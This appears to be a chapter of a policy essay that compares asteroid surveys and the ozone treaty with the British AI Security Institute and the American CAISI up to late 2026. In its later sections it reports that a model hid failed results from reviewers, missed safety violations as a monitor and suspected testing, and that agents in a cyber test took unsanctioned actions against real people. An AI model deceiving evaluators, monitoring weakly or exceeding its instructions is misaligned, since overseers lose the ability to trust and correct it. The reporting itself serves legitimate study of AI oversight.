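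Astronomers can estimate how many they have missed from how often they see the same objects again. If 95 of every 100 large asteroids in a new sweep of the sky are already in the catalogue, then roughly 95 per cent of the total are known. Once they have calculated the known orbits and found that none leads to a collision in the next century, nearly all the remaining risk comes from undiscovered objects:

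remaining risk ≈ average risk × share still undiscovered

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord gives the figures for objects between one and ten kilometres across. The same method works for objects at least 140 metres across, which hit Earth about once every 20,000 years.

| Diameter | Estimated number | Share found | Risk in an average century | Remaining risk over the next century |
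|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 km | 920 | 95% | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 120,000 |
| 140 m or more | 25,000 | About 45% | 1 in 200 | About 1 in 360 |

The calculation assumes that undiscovered objects are as likely to hit Earth as known ones. A search shows that most of the large asteroids are not on course to hit Earth. It doesn't change their paths, but it would give people decades to act if one were headed here.

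Congress set the 140-metre goal in 2005, asking NASA to find 90 per cent of these smaller objects by the end of 2020. NASA missed the deadline by a wide margin. It was spending only about $4 million a year on the search in 2005, and Congress didn't fund a dedicated space telescope until much later. NASA plans to launch that telescope, NEO Surveyor, no earlier than September 2027. The new Rubin Observatory in Chile should also find many of the missing objects.

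On 26 September 2022, NASA tested a way to deflect asteroids by crashing its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 150 metres across that orbits a larger one. The collision shortened Dimorphos's orbit of 11 hours and 55 minutes by 33 minutes, far more than the 73 seconds NASA had set as the minimum for success. But it changed the asteroid's speed by only about 2.7 millimetres per second. The same push on a lone asteroid of that size orbiting the Sun would shift its position by roughly 250 kilometres a year, so moving it by the Earth's radius of 6,400 kilometres would take about 25 years. A heavier spacecraft, or several, would need less time, but deflection would still depend on finding the asteroid early.

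The most serious alarm so far involved an asteroid below the official size threshold. Astronomers using a telescope in Chile discovered 2024 YR4, which is about 60 metres across, in December 2024. On 18 February 2025 NASA put the chance that it would hit Earth in December 2032 at 3.1 per cent, the highest it had recorded for an object of that size or larger. An impact could have devastated a city. Within a week the estimate fell to about 0.004 per cent.

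Such a rise and fall is normal. Suppose astronomers know only that an asteroid will pass somewhere along a line 800,000 kilometres long that crosses Earth, which is about 13,000 kilometres wide. If every point is equally likely, the chance of a collision is 1.6 per cent. If better observations halve the line and Earth is still on it, the chance doubles. It drops to almost nothing once the line shrinks enough to leave Earth out. The public alarm ended because astronomers had an answer, rather than through the boredom and discouragement that Downs described.

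NASA could meet the 140-metre goal in full and still leave most asteroids capable of destroying a city undiscovered. Comets from the outer solar system are another gap, since astronomers may spot them only a year or two before impact. Astronomers first counted the objects that could cause a global catastrophe and turned to smaller ones after finding most of them, so the shift was not a way to protect the survey.

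### Were these problems easier from the start?

Both groups measured their progress by things closely tied to the harm. A tonne of CFCs that is never made cannot reach the stratosphere, and every large asteroid that astronomers find and rule out reduces the remaining risk. Limits on missile launchers were not tied to the danger in this way, because the superpowers could obey them and still add thousands of warheads.

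The ozone negotiators also faced fairly weak opposition. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, DuPont alone about a quarter, and the same companies could profit from selling substitutes. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared estimates of the two treaties' costs and benefits for the United States. The US government estimated that phasing out CFCs would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it $1,373 billion in benefits, even if no other country acted. The economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer estimated that the Kyoto Protocol would cost the country $325 billion and bring it $12 billion in benefits. On these figures, the US government needed little persuasion to protect the ozone layer, and no climate secretariat, however well designed, could have made cutting emissions as attractive.

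This objection is largely right, but some of the advantages came from the treaty itself. DuPont stopped most of its research on substitutes around 1980, when regulation looked unlikely, and resumed it in 1986 as the negotiations advanced. Governments also banned trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty, so staying out became expensive.

Results also varied within the treaty. Developed countries were due to stop using methyl bromide, a pesticide that also destroys ozone, in farming by 2005. American strawberry and tomato growers said they had no adequate substitute, and that year the United States obtained exemptions for more than a third of its original consumption. The growers gave up most uses over the following decade, but the rules and panels that had ended CFC production worked much more slowly against an organised group with more to lose.

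The asteroid survey had no such opponents, but it still missed its second deadline by years. Few people in Congress cared enough to pay for a new telescope.

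## The UK AI Safety Institute becomes the AI Security Institute

The British government began funding research on dangerous AI almost as soon as it took an interest, whereas NASA waited years for money to look for smaller asteroids. In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, ministers set up a Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million. That November the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute (AISI), whose staff test the most capable AI models, often called frontier models, for dangerous abilities.

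A new government renamed the UK AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and removed bias from its list of subjects. Some critics feared that it would neglect the risk of AI systems getting out of control, but its directors warned the prime minister about that risk in November 2026.

### The taskforce and the Bletchley summit

The companies that build frontier models had a part in the institute's origins. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the institute to a 2023 Downing Street meeting between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of three of these companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled that the pace of progress had surprised even the three executives.

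When Sunak announced AISI on 26 October 2023, he said that in the most unlikely but extreme cases, humanity could lose control of AI completely. He quoted a statement in which hundreds of experts ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, though he added that nobody needed to lose sleep over it yet. A week later, at a summit at Bletchley Park, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that mentioned the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

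Ministers gave the institute a more modest task. Their foreword to *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), a paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity". DSIT's *AI Safety Institute overview* (2023) gives the mission as "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The institute would not regulate companies or make policy. According to the Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety*, it would evaluate four kinds of risk: misuse, societal impacts, the safety and security of AI systems, and loss of control, in which people can no longer oversee, correct or stop advanced AI.

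AISI's remit ranged from bias and misinformation to humans losing control of the technology, as UKAuthority's *UK Government launches AI Safety Institute* reported. This was a wider range of harms than the summit had concentrated on. The summit's organisers had chosen to focus on misuse and loss of control, and pointed out that other international bodies were already working on wider social risks (UK government's *AI Safety Summit introduction*). Some participants suggested that these social risks were themselves an urgent threat to democracy, human rights and equality, according to the chair's summary from the UK government.

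The taskforce's work did narrow when it became permanent. It had also been responsible for finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening British AI capabilities. Markson (2023), in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*, explains that these jobs stayed in the department, while the institute took only the safety research and testing. The institute therefore did not have to promote the technology whose dangers it was studying.

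### The statement of 24 February 2025

Labour won the July 2024 general election after promising binding regulation of the few companies that develop the most powerful models. Peter Kyle, Labour's technology secretary, announced AISI's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Earlier that week Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign a declaration at an AI summit in Paris, where Vice-President JD Vance attacked heavy regulation and what he saw as hand-wringing about safety.

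Kyle explained the decision ten days later in a written statement to Parliament (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). He began by saying that economic growth would be impossible unless the government dealt with the risks of AI. He then listed the institute's concerns as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office. Kyle also promised that AISI would test models from any country. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released a powerful open model about a month earlier.

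Near the end, Kyle cited the *International AI Safety Report*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, as a warning that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. He wrote that nobody yet knew the full extent of these risks, but that the country must not ignore them.

| Area of risk | Remit in November 2023 | Kyle's statement |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | One of four areas | The main subject, with a new team for crime |
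| Societal impacts | One of four areas | Bias and free speech set aside |
| Safety and security of AI systems | One of four areas | Cooperation with the National Cyber Security Centre |
| Loss of control | One of four areas | A paragraph near the end, as a risk for the future |

Kyle said the new name reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on", and that the team's work "doesn't centre on" free speech or deciding what counts as bias. In a letter the same day to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) presented this as a decision about the future, writing that the institute "will not focus on" such issues. He also said the change matched public expectations, but gave no evidence of what those were.

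The letter is the more accurate of the two. AISI's founding remit included bias, and it had done some work on the subject. In February 2024, for example, it drew attention to image generators that mostly produced non-white faces when users asked for "a poor white person".

Kyle narrowed the range of harms, keeping the most severe and dropping some that were already affecting people. Diplomats later did much the same when they rewrote the final text of the 2026 Non-Proliferation Treaty review. Kyle's tone was milder than Sunak's, since he did not mention extinction. But if AISI had been trying to survive by giving up its catastrophic framing, it would have kept bias as a concern and dropped weapons and loss of control.

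The statement also left out the binding rules promised in Labour's manifesto, although Kyle wrote about tests and partnerships with companies. The government had still not introduced the rules in 2026, when Ritchie argued in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that a government led by Andy Burnham should keep the promise.

Kyle did not give American politics as a reason for the new name, but it may have influenced him. Bias and online speech had become partisan subjects in Washington, and AISI needed American companies to cooperate. If so, the change fits the pattern Selznick described, in which an organisation gives up a secondary aim to keep a partner it cannot do without. The only evidence for this is the timing, and a new minister who cared about national security could have made the same choice without any pressure.

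### Objections to the new name

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the social effects of data and AI, objected to the AI Security Institute dropping its focus on bias. Michael Birtwistle, an associate director at the Ada Lovelace Institute, said in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* that a range of harms the government had promised to tackle might now go unaddressed. Birtwistle pointed to scandals in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain. In the best-known Dutch case, tax officials wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud, partly because a scoring system treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. Birtwistle also warned that inaction on bias could turn the public against AI.

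Kyle answered that other parts of his department dealt with bias, through work on AI assurance (checking that AI systems are safe and reliable) and a grant competition called the Fairness Innovation Challenge. The competition had offered up to £400,000 in 2023, a tiny fraction of AISI's budget. Birtwistle was right to doubt that anyone had a serious plan to replace the work the institute was giving up.

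Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute in New York, worried about AISI's new partners. Kyle had announced that the institute would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the defence ministry's research arm, at a time when AI companies were starting to sell frontier models for military use. Khlaaf argued that these models have security flaws that let attackers manipulate them or extract sensitive training data. She welcomed the possibility that AISI would investigate such flaws, but feared that superficial checks would let governments declare the models fit for defence before they were ready. She wanted evaluators who were insulated from partnerships with industry.

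The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, came closest to charging that AISI was abandoning the danger it was founded to address. Its *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) distinguished safety, which covers any harm, from security, which usually implies an attacker. The group expected AISI to study only harms with a clear perpetrator and to neglect systems that go wrong by themselves, which it compared to ignoring the safety of an aeroplane "and only worrying about who the pilot is". It thought the value of work on bias was debatable, so restoring that work would not have answered its objection.

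The group published this on the day of Kyle's speech in Munich, before he assured Parliament that the institute would also study risks from the models themselves. One paragraph in a ministerial statement doesn't guarantee that anyone will do the work, so what AISI did next is a better test of the objection.

### Research, staff and money after the change

Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change". In February 2024, a year before the renaming, it had about two dozen researchers, according to AI Safety Institute (2024). It had started testing models before release and had recruited Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, to lead research on societal impacts (AI Safety Institute). It also provided the secretariat for Bengio's international report, which its founders modelled on the IPCC's assessments.

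AISI grew after 2025. It later reported having more than 100 technical staff and funding of £66 million a year, whereas the taskforce had started with £100 million. Its research on loss of control grew too. In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund that began with £15 million for research on making AI systems behave as people intend. In April 2026 it published tests of whether models would sabotage AI safety research when assigned to work on it.

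Some of the social research continued under other names. A team called Human Influence studied sycophancy, models' tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and another programme dealt with societal resilience. In December 2025 AISI researchers and academic colleagues reported in *Science* on experiments in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed politics with AI models. The methods that made a model more persuasive also tended to make its statements less accurate. Sunak had named misinformation as one of the social harms in 2023, and these were probably the largest experiments on it with AI models.

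Kyle's assurance therefore holds up fairly well for loss of control and persuasion, but poorly for discrimination. The Center for AI Policy's fear had not come true by 2026. Publications and budgets are an incomplete test, though, because AISI keeps part of its work secret. It also says it has "evolved and sharpened" its research in response to government priorities as well as changes in the technology (AI Security Institute).

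OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) describes the renaming as broadening the mandate to include cyberattacks and other hostile uses of AI. That is wrong about cyberattacks, which AISI had studied from the beginning, but the work on fraud and child abuse was new. These crimes are serious but do not threaten civilisation, so in this respect the institute moved towards more ordinary harms.

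### Access without legal powers

AISI's main work depends on companies letting it examine models before public release. In April 2026 it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos and showed that the model could exploit security weaknesses. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that other governments became interested in learning from the institute. In June a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of a handful of organisations that had access to both Mythos and a later model, Fable, before release (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

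The arrangement gives companies free help from specialists who look for ways around their safeguards, and it often gives the testers deeper access than an ordinary customer has. But Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has no legal power to make a company share anything. Only new legislation could give it that power.

In early September 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, and the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, raised the report in the Commons (AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*). On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep the new models from AISI until American agencies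 had reviewed them. Kelly (2026) writes in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior American official told Politico that the companies were American and that this was "our policy with every new frontier model".

Access resumed after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. By then the companies had released the models, so AISI had lost the chance to find flaws in these versions before customers did. A British law might not have helped much, since an American company facing conflicting demands would probably obey its own government. Ministers could threaten to keep an untested model out of the British market, but that would mostly hurt British users.

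Because AISI depends on the companies' goodwill, it also has a reason to be gentle with them, as Khlaaf had feared. In Selznick's terms this would be informal co-optation, the kind of influence that the land-grant colleges had over the TVA. There is some evidence of it. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published the day after news that access had resumed, the institute wrote that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers. But it had never been a regulator, and it has gone on publishing unflattering results about models from the companies it relies on. Its record suggests that it is cautious about remedies but still willing to report risks.

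Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI should prepare for early access to become less certain. They suggest that it help British companies become trusted testers of AI, a business the government thinks could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. They also suggest more research on ways to trace what AI agents do, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, such as writing and running code. The institute would then be moving on to new goals, as the March of Dimes did, but because it might lose its method, while the danger remained. Setting standards for a commercial testing industry would also take it further from Sunak's original concern with catastrophe.

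### The letter to the prime minister

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026. On 29 November, AISI's directors sent him *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), a four-page warning about the use of AI to build AI. Henry de Zoete had advised Sunak on the subject in 2023. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) gives the fullest account of the letter's argument.

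They started from the premise that nobody knows how to ensure that an AI model will consistently act as its developers intend. They also wrote that no reliable evidence suggests current safety techniques can make more capable systems safe.

AI companies were handing over more of their research to such systems. OpenAI had valued its research agents' work in September at about twice what it paid its human researchers, not counting shares. Anthropic had estimated that AI led 26 per cent of its research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. If AI could eventually build more capable AI without any human involvement, researchers would call the process recursive self-improvement. De Zoete and Burnikell said it was highly uncertain how far this would go.

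The directors were mainly concerned that AI systems could take over more of AI development and speed it up while people became less able to monitor them. They stressed how unsure they were, but concluded that if development continued on its present path, AI could improve faster than people's means of supervising and controlling it. They added that the resulting harm could be significant.

AISI explained the mechanism in its *Technical primer*, a public guide issued at the same time. A more capable model can do more research, which can produce a still more capable model. Faster progress would bring dangerous abilities sooner, such as helping with biological weapons, and leave testers less time to measure them and develop safeguards. Each generation of models would also have more influence on the next. The institute noted that progress might slow down as well as speed up.

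Faisal reports that when AISI evaluated OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the model hid failed results from reviewers. When evaluators used Astra to review transcripts, it missed known safety violations in 19 per cent of them, and in 51 per cent when it could also read the chain of thought, a model's written reasoning. These misses matter for oversight because companies use AI models to monitor other AI models. Astra suspected that it was being tested in 85 per cent of runs, so it might behave differently outside a test.

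Loss of control had returned to the centre of British policy, but the wording was more restrained than Sunak's in 2023. The passages that Burnham read out to Parliament mention harm but not extinction or mass death.

### What Burnham did with the warning

The next day, Burnham read two passages from the letter to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs who question the prime minister, and asked AISI to publish the whole text that afternoon. The transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) shows how a politician can strengthen a warning. After reading the passage on recursive self-improvement, Burnham remarked that the prospect seemed to have "come a lot closer in recent months". *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, attributed that remark to the institute. Burnham also told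 the MPs that he did not want to alarm anybody.

He then set out four principles for an international agreement, which he called the Manchester Compact:

- People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and to intervene.
- Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage the risks. Burnham suggested that some might work inside the companies.
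- AI should serve public purposes such as medicine, and developers should keep powerful models away from people who would misuse them.

Burnham wants the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, to agree the compact during Britain's presidency in 2027. G20 leaders are due to meet that November, but he admitted that the world could not wait that long to act. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says AISI will publish proposals for international standards before a G20 meeting in Miami in mid-December 2026. Burnham also offered AISI's expertise to other countries and created a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

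The government's latest budget included another £500 million for frontier model testing, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. AISI will get only part of it. None of these measures requires a company to submit a model for testing. Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help, so for now the institute has a larger audience but no new powers.

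### Testing or outside alarm

Burnham told the committee that AISI, other heads of government and conversations with the companies' leaders had prompted him to speak out. He called the institute a "global asset" and credited Sunak with founding it. Three years of testing may have given the warning its authority, or the institute may have put into official language what a frightened public and the companies were already saying.

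AISI's concern predated the autumn. In May 2026 Jade Leung, then both its chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, told reporters that she lay awake over how fast the technology was moving compared with governments. On 28 July, during an AISI test of hacking skills, AI agents with internet access took sustained action against real people, beyond anything the testers had asked for. AISI concluded that harm could come from agents acting outside their instructions as well as from people misusing them (Dunton, in *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*). The Center for AI Policy had accused it of overlooking this kind of harm.

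The incident was also an embarrassment for a body that advises others on safety. According to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute suspended its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most testing around the start of October, with tighter controls on internet access and live monitoring of each run. On 12 October it wrote that progress in AI had outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk. Burnham read much the same message to MPs seven weeks later.

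Outside events better explain why the prime minister listened. In the summer, Manthorpe found in *Andy Burnham's AI Question* that AI was not a priority for Burnham. Anthropic had already warned in June that recursive self-improvement might begin soon and called for AI companies to prepare for a coordinated slowdown (Stokel-Walker 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*). In September Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years at more than 10 per cent, and MPs questioned Burnham about the dangers. Later that month a group of heads of state jointly called for control of frontier AI. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, responded that they should go further (Brakel 2026, *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self-improvement*).

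In the last week of November, a cyberattack forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline. Burnham said there was evidence that the attackers had used AI. He reported that organisations had notified the National Cyber Security Centre of more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. A parliamentary committee had published a report on AI safety two weeks earlier, and one of its members, Liam Byrne, thought Burnham's principles echoed many of the committee's own. Burnham found it "unbelievable" how quickly the issue had grown since he took office.

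The directors took their figures on how much research AI now does from the companies' own estimates, which AISI could not have obtained by testing models. The finding that AI reviewers miss violations came from AISI's evaluations. Few people outside the companies had the access and skill to show how poorly a new model performed as a supervisor, whereas anyone could have quoted Anthropic's 26 per cent. Burnham could also cite officials who weren't selling a product or running a campaign, which would have been harder if his only advisers had been Amodei and Hassabis.

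Testing therefore explains the warning's authority much better than its timing. Downs expected an institution created at a peak of public concern to still exist when attention returned. This one did, and by then it had more staff and knew the problem better. Ministers had changed its name and dropped one of its subjects, but its research on loss of control had continued.

This does not show that AISI would speak as plainly to a government that did not want to hear it. Burnham had promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20's agenda, and the letter reached him the day before he was due to appear before the committee. Michels predicted that officials avoid antagonising those who can harm their organisation. It would be a harder test of that prediction if the directors had to send a similar letter to a minister who wanted good news about AI and growth, or criticise a company that had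 just threatened to withdraw its models.

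## The US AI Safety Institute and the international network

AISI's directors have not yet given bad news to a government that doesn't want to hear it. Since January 2025 their American counterparts have worked for an administration that distrusts the word "safety". The American organisation opened in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, when it was also given new tasks, and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. The second renaming changed very little. White House officials had started to take over the running of the centre several months earlier.

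### From safety to "demonstrable" risks

President Biden signed an executive order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI on 30 October 2023, and the Commerce Department announced the institute two days later, as the Bletchley summit opened. The order described three ways a powerful model might endanger the country: by helping people without expertise make weapons of mass destruction, by enabling serious cyberattacks, or by deceiving people to escape human control. The institute was therefore founded partly to address loss of control, and its remit also covered public safety and individual rights.

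The department put the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards and doesn't regulate companies. An unofficial wiki, EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, gives its first budget as $10 million and says that more than 280 organisations had joined its research consortium by December 2024. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in August 2024 to let the institute test models before release. Late that year, the institute published the results of joint tests with AISI on one model from each company.

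Biden's order also required developers to tell the Commerce Department about their largest training runs and the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and the institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, left the next month. In June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced the institute's new name. He complained that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators.

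CAISI's new job was to be the AI industry's main point of contact in the government. It would test models for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", a phrase that still appears in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It would also look for hidden flaws in foreign AI systems and help protect American companies from "burdensome and unnecessary" regulation abroad.

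The word "demonstrable" excludes more than it seems to, because testers can show that a model finds a flaw in software but can't demonstrate in advance that people will lose control of a future system. The mandate no longer mentioned individual rights, and it didn't mention loss of control, although the words "such as" left room for other dangers. The range of harms had narrowed more than their severity, since a biological weapon could kill millions of people. Peter Kyle had made a similar choice in Britain four months earlier, but he kept a paragraph on risks from the models themselves.

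CAISI also became responsible for promoting the technology it tested. In slides from March 2026, NIST (2026) listed CAISI's five areas of focus: spreading AI use through the American economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. Britain's taskforce had given up promotional work when it became a permanent institute. An office with both jobs has a reason to publicise the faults of foreign models more readily than those of American ones, and CAISI's best-known reports were about DeepSeek, the Chinese company. Those reports don't prove bias, because American companies showed CAISI unreleased models in confidence, while anyone could download DeepSeek's.

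The work on national security continued throughout. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes a group of experts from several departments, set up to test AI models for dangers to national security. The group kept growing after the institute became CAISI.

CAISI's access to companies also grew. In April 2026 Anthropic at first gave Claude Mythos only to selected organisations, because it was so good at finding security flaws. The administration had dismissed safety testing until then, but Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported in early May that it was reconsidering. Under one plan, the Pentagon would have tested any model that federal, state or local governments used. The next day CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing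 as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that CAISI had also renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit the new administration's priorities. The Miami Herald reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then.

### The order of 2 June 2026

Four weeks later, Trump gave the lead role in testing to other agencies. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), required the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to create classified tests of how well AI models can hack, and to design a voluntary system for reviewing the most capable models before release. The director of the NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, decides which models are capable enough to qualify.

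The order does not name CAISI. It tells the three agencies to consult the commerce secretary, through NIST. A draft from May did not yet give the secretary this role, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a comparison of the two texts by the lobbying firm BGR.

| | CAISI's testing | Order of 2 June |
|---|---|---|
| Who leads | Commerce Department, through NIST | Treasury, NSA and CISA |
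| Dangers tested | Mainly cyber, biological and chemical | Cyber |
| Secrecy | Unclassified, with some results made public | Classified |
| Companies' participation | Voluntary | Voluntary |

Under the voluntary system, a developer can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The public might have to wait longer. The May draft had allowed 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14. The signed order states that nothing in it authorises compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

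In May, CAISI announced three new agreements to test models before release. NIST notes that Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had also told the centre to work with leading American developers on evaluating their models. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, overlooks this when it calls the June order the administration's first direct involvement in testing models before release. The order covered only one kind of danger. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it frames AI as both a strategic asset and a new route for attackers, which would leave out a system that caused harm without any attacker.

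There is a reasonable case for keeping the tests secret. A published test of hacking ability could show criminals which model to use, and companies could train their models on the questions. Classified tests can also draw on what the NSA knows about foreign hackers. The case for hiding the rules of the review system is weaker. According to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, the administration had finished them by 3 August. It discussed them the next day with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies but had no plans to publish them, Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

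Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported that companies outside the meeting might not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary than anything under Biden. Thierer wants less regulation, so people who want stricter oversight were not the only ones complaining about secrecy.

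### The instruction to stop publishing

On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, *The Wall Street Journal* published Amrith Ramkumar's article "White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow". Citing unnamed sources, it reported that administration officials, including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the order. The officials were increasingly worried that people would use models such as Mythos to launch cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the article.

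Others in the administration thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, told the *Journal* only that many agencies contributed to the president's AI agenda.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked the White House in a letter on 26 June to let CAISI publish as much as possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He accepted that the NSA should deal with threats to national security, but argued that public findings help other researchers and warn businesses about security flaws in Chinese models. He appealed to the administration's own aim of beating China and did not mention catastrophe. He addressed the letter to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and copied Lutnick, whose department included CAISI.

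The centre continued to publish some work. NIST's page lists its assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, a week after the *Journal*'s article. In October and November the centre also issued guidance for AI developers and testers. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News in November, is therefore too broad in saying that the centre had "stopped publishing its research". A pause on most reports about individual models, with an exception for at least one Chinese model, fits the evidence better. Such an exception would also fit the centre's work, which includes tracking competition with China.

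### "Super intelligence"

On 29 September Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The change applies to official communications, websites, reports and policy documents but does not alter existing laws, according to Free Press Journal's *'Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence': President Donald Trump Signs Executive Order*. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, 2026).

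Technology executives had met Trump at the White House that day and signed a separate accord, according to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026). Trump asked them for "tremendous self-policing", but the administration has not explained how it will check whether they keep their promises. Politico described the order as an attempt to rebrand the technology amid calls to rein it in, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

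Until then, researchers had mostly used "superintelligence" to mean a future AI far better than people at almost everything. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the word familiar with a 2014 book about how such a system might destroy humanity. Federal agencies now use this word, which is central to the catastrophic framing, as praise for AI of every kind, including spam filters.

CAISI became CAISSI because of this order, but its mandate hardly changed. Purdue University's *National Institute of Standards and Technology* reproduces the mandate's opening sentence from CAISI's time, and the new version differs only in the name and in using "SI" instead of "AI". The other tasks are also nearly word for word those of June 2025. The Associated Press puts the centre's funding at $10 million a year, the same amount as in March 2024 and about an eighth of AISI's budget. The centre gained no new powers.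 Companies still decide whether to let it test their models, and it can't stop a release.

### What has survived

The government as a whole still has access to AI companies, but it is less clear how much of that access goes to CAISI. When the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI in September to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them, it evidently expected those agencies to see the models first. The NSA and the other agencies named in the June order now also have a claim to that access. OpenAI had called for CAISI to be strengthened shortly before the *Journal*'s article. It may value the centre's technical help, but a company would also have reason to prefer a small office of specialists, with no power to block a model, over an intelligence agency or a regulator.

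The staff have kept at least some of their expertise. On 24 November they asked for comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), draft guidance for measuring how much an AI model adds to what a person could do without it. NIST also lists work on the statistics of model testing and a joint project with AISI in its 2026 news.

Loss of control is the most surprising topic to have survived. In October, after a summer of reports about AI agents acting outside their instructions, CAISSI, the NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). They define an "SI control incident" as one in which AI agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take and that break the limits or human oversight their operator imposed. The incident does not count if an attacker tricked the agent into it. This is a different risk from the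 one in the June order, which was about people using AI to attack.

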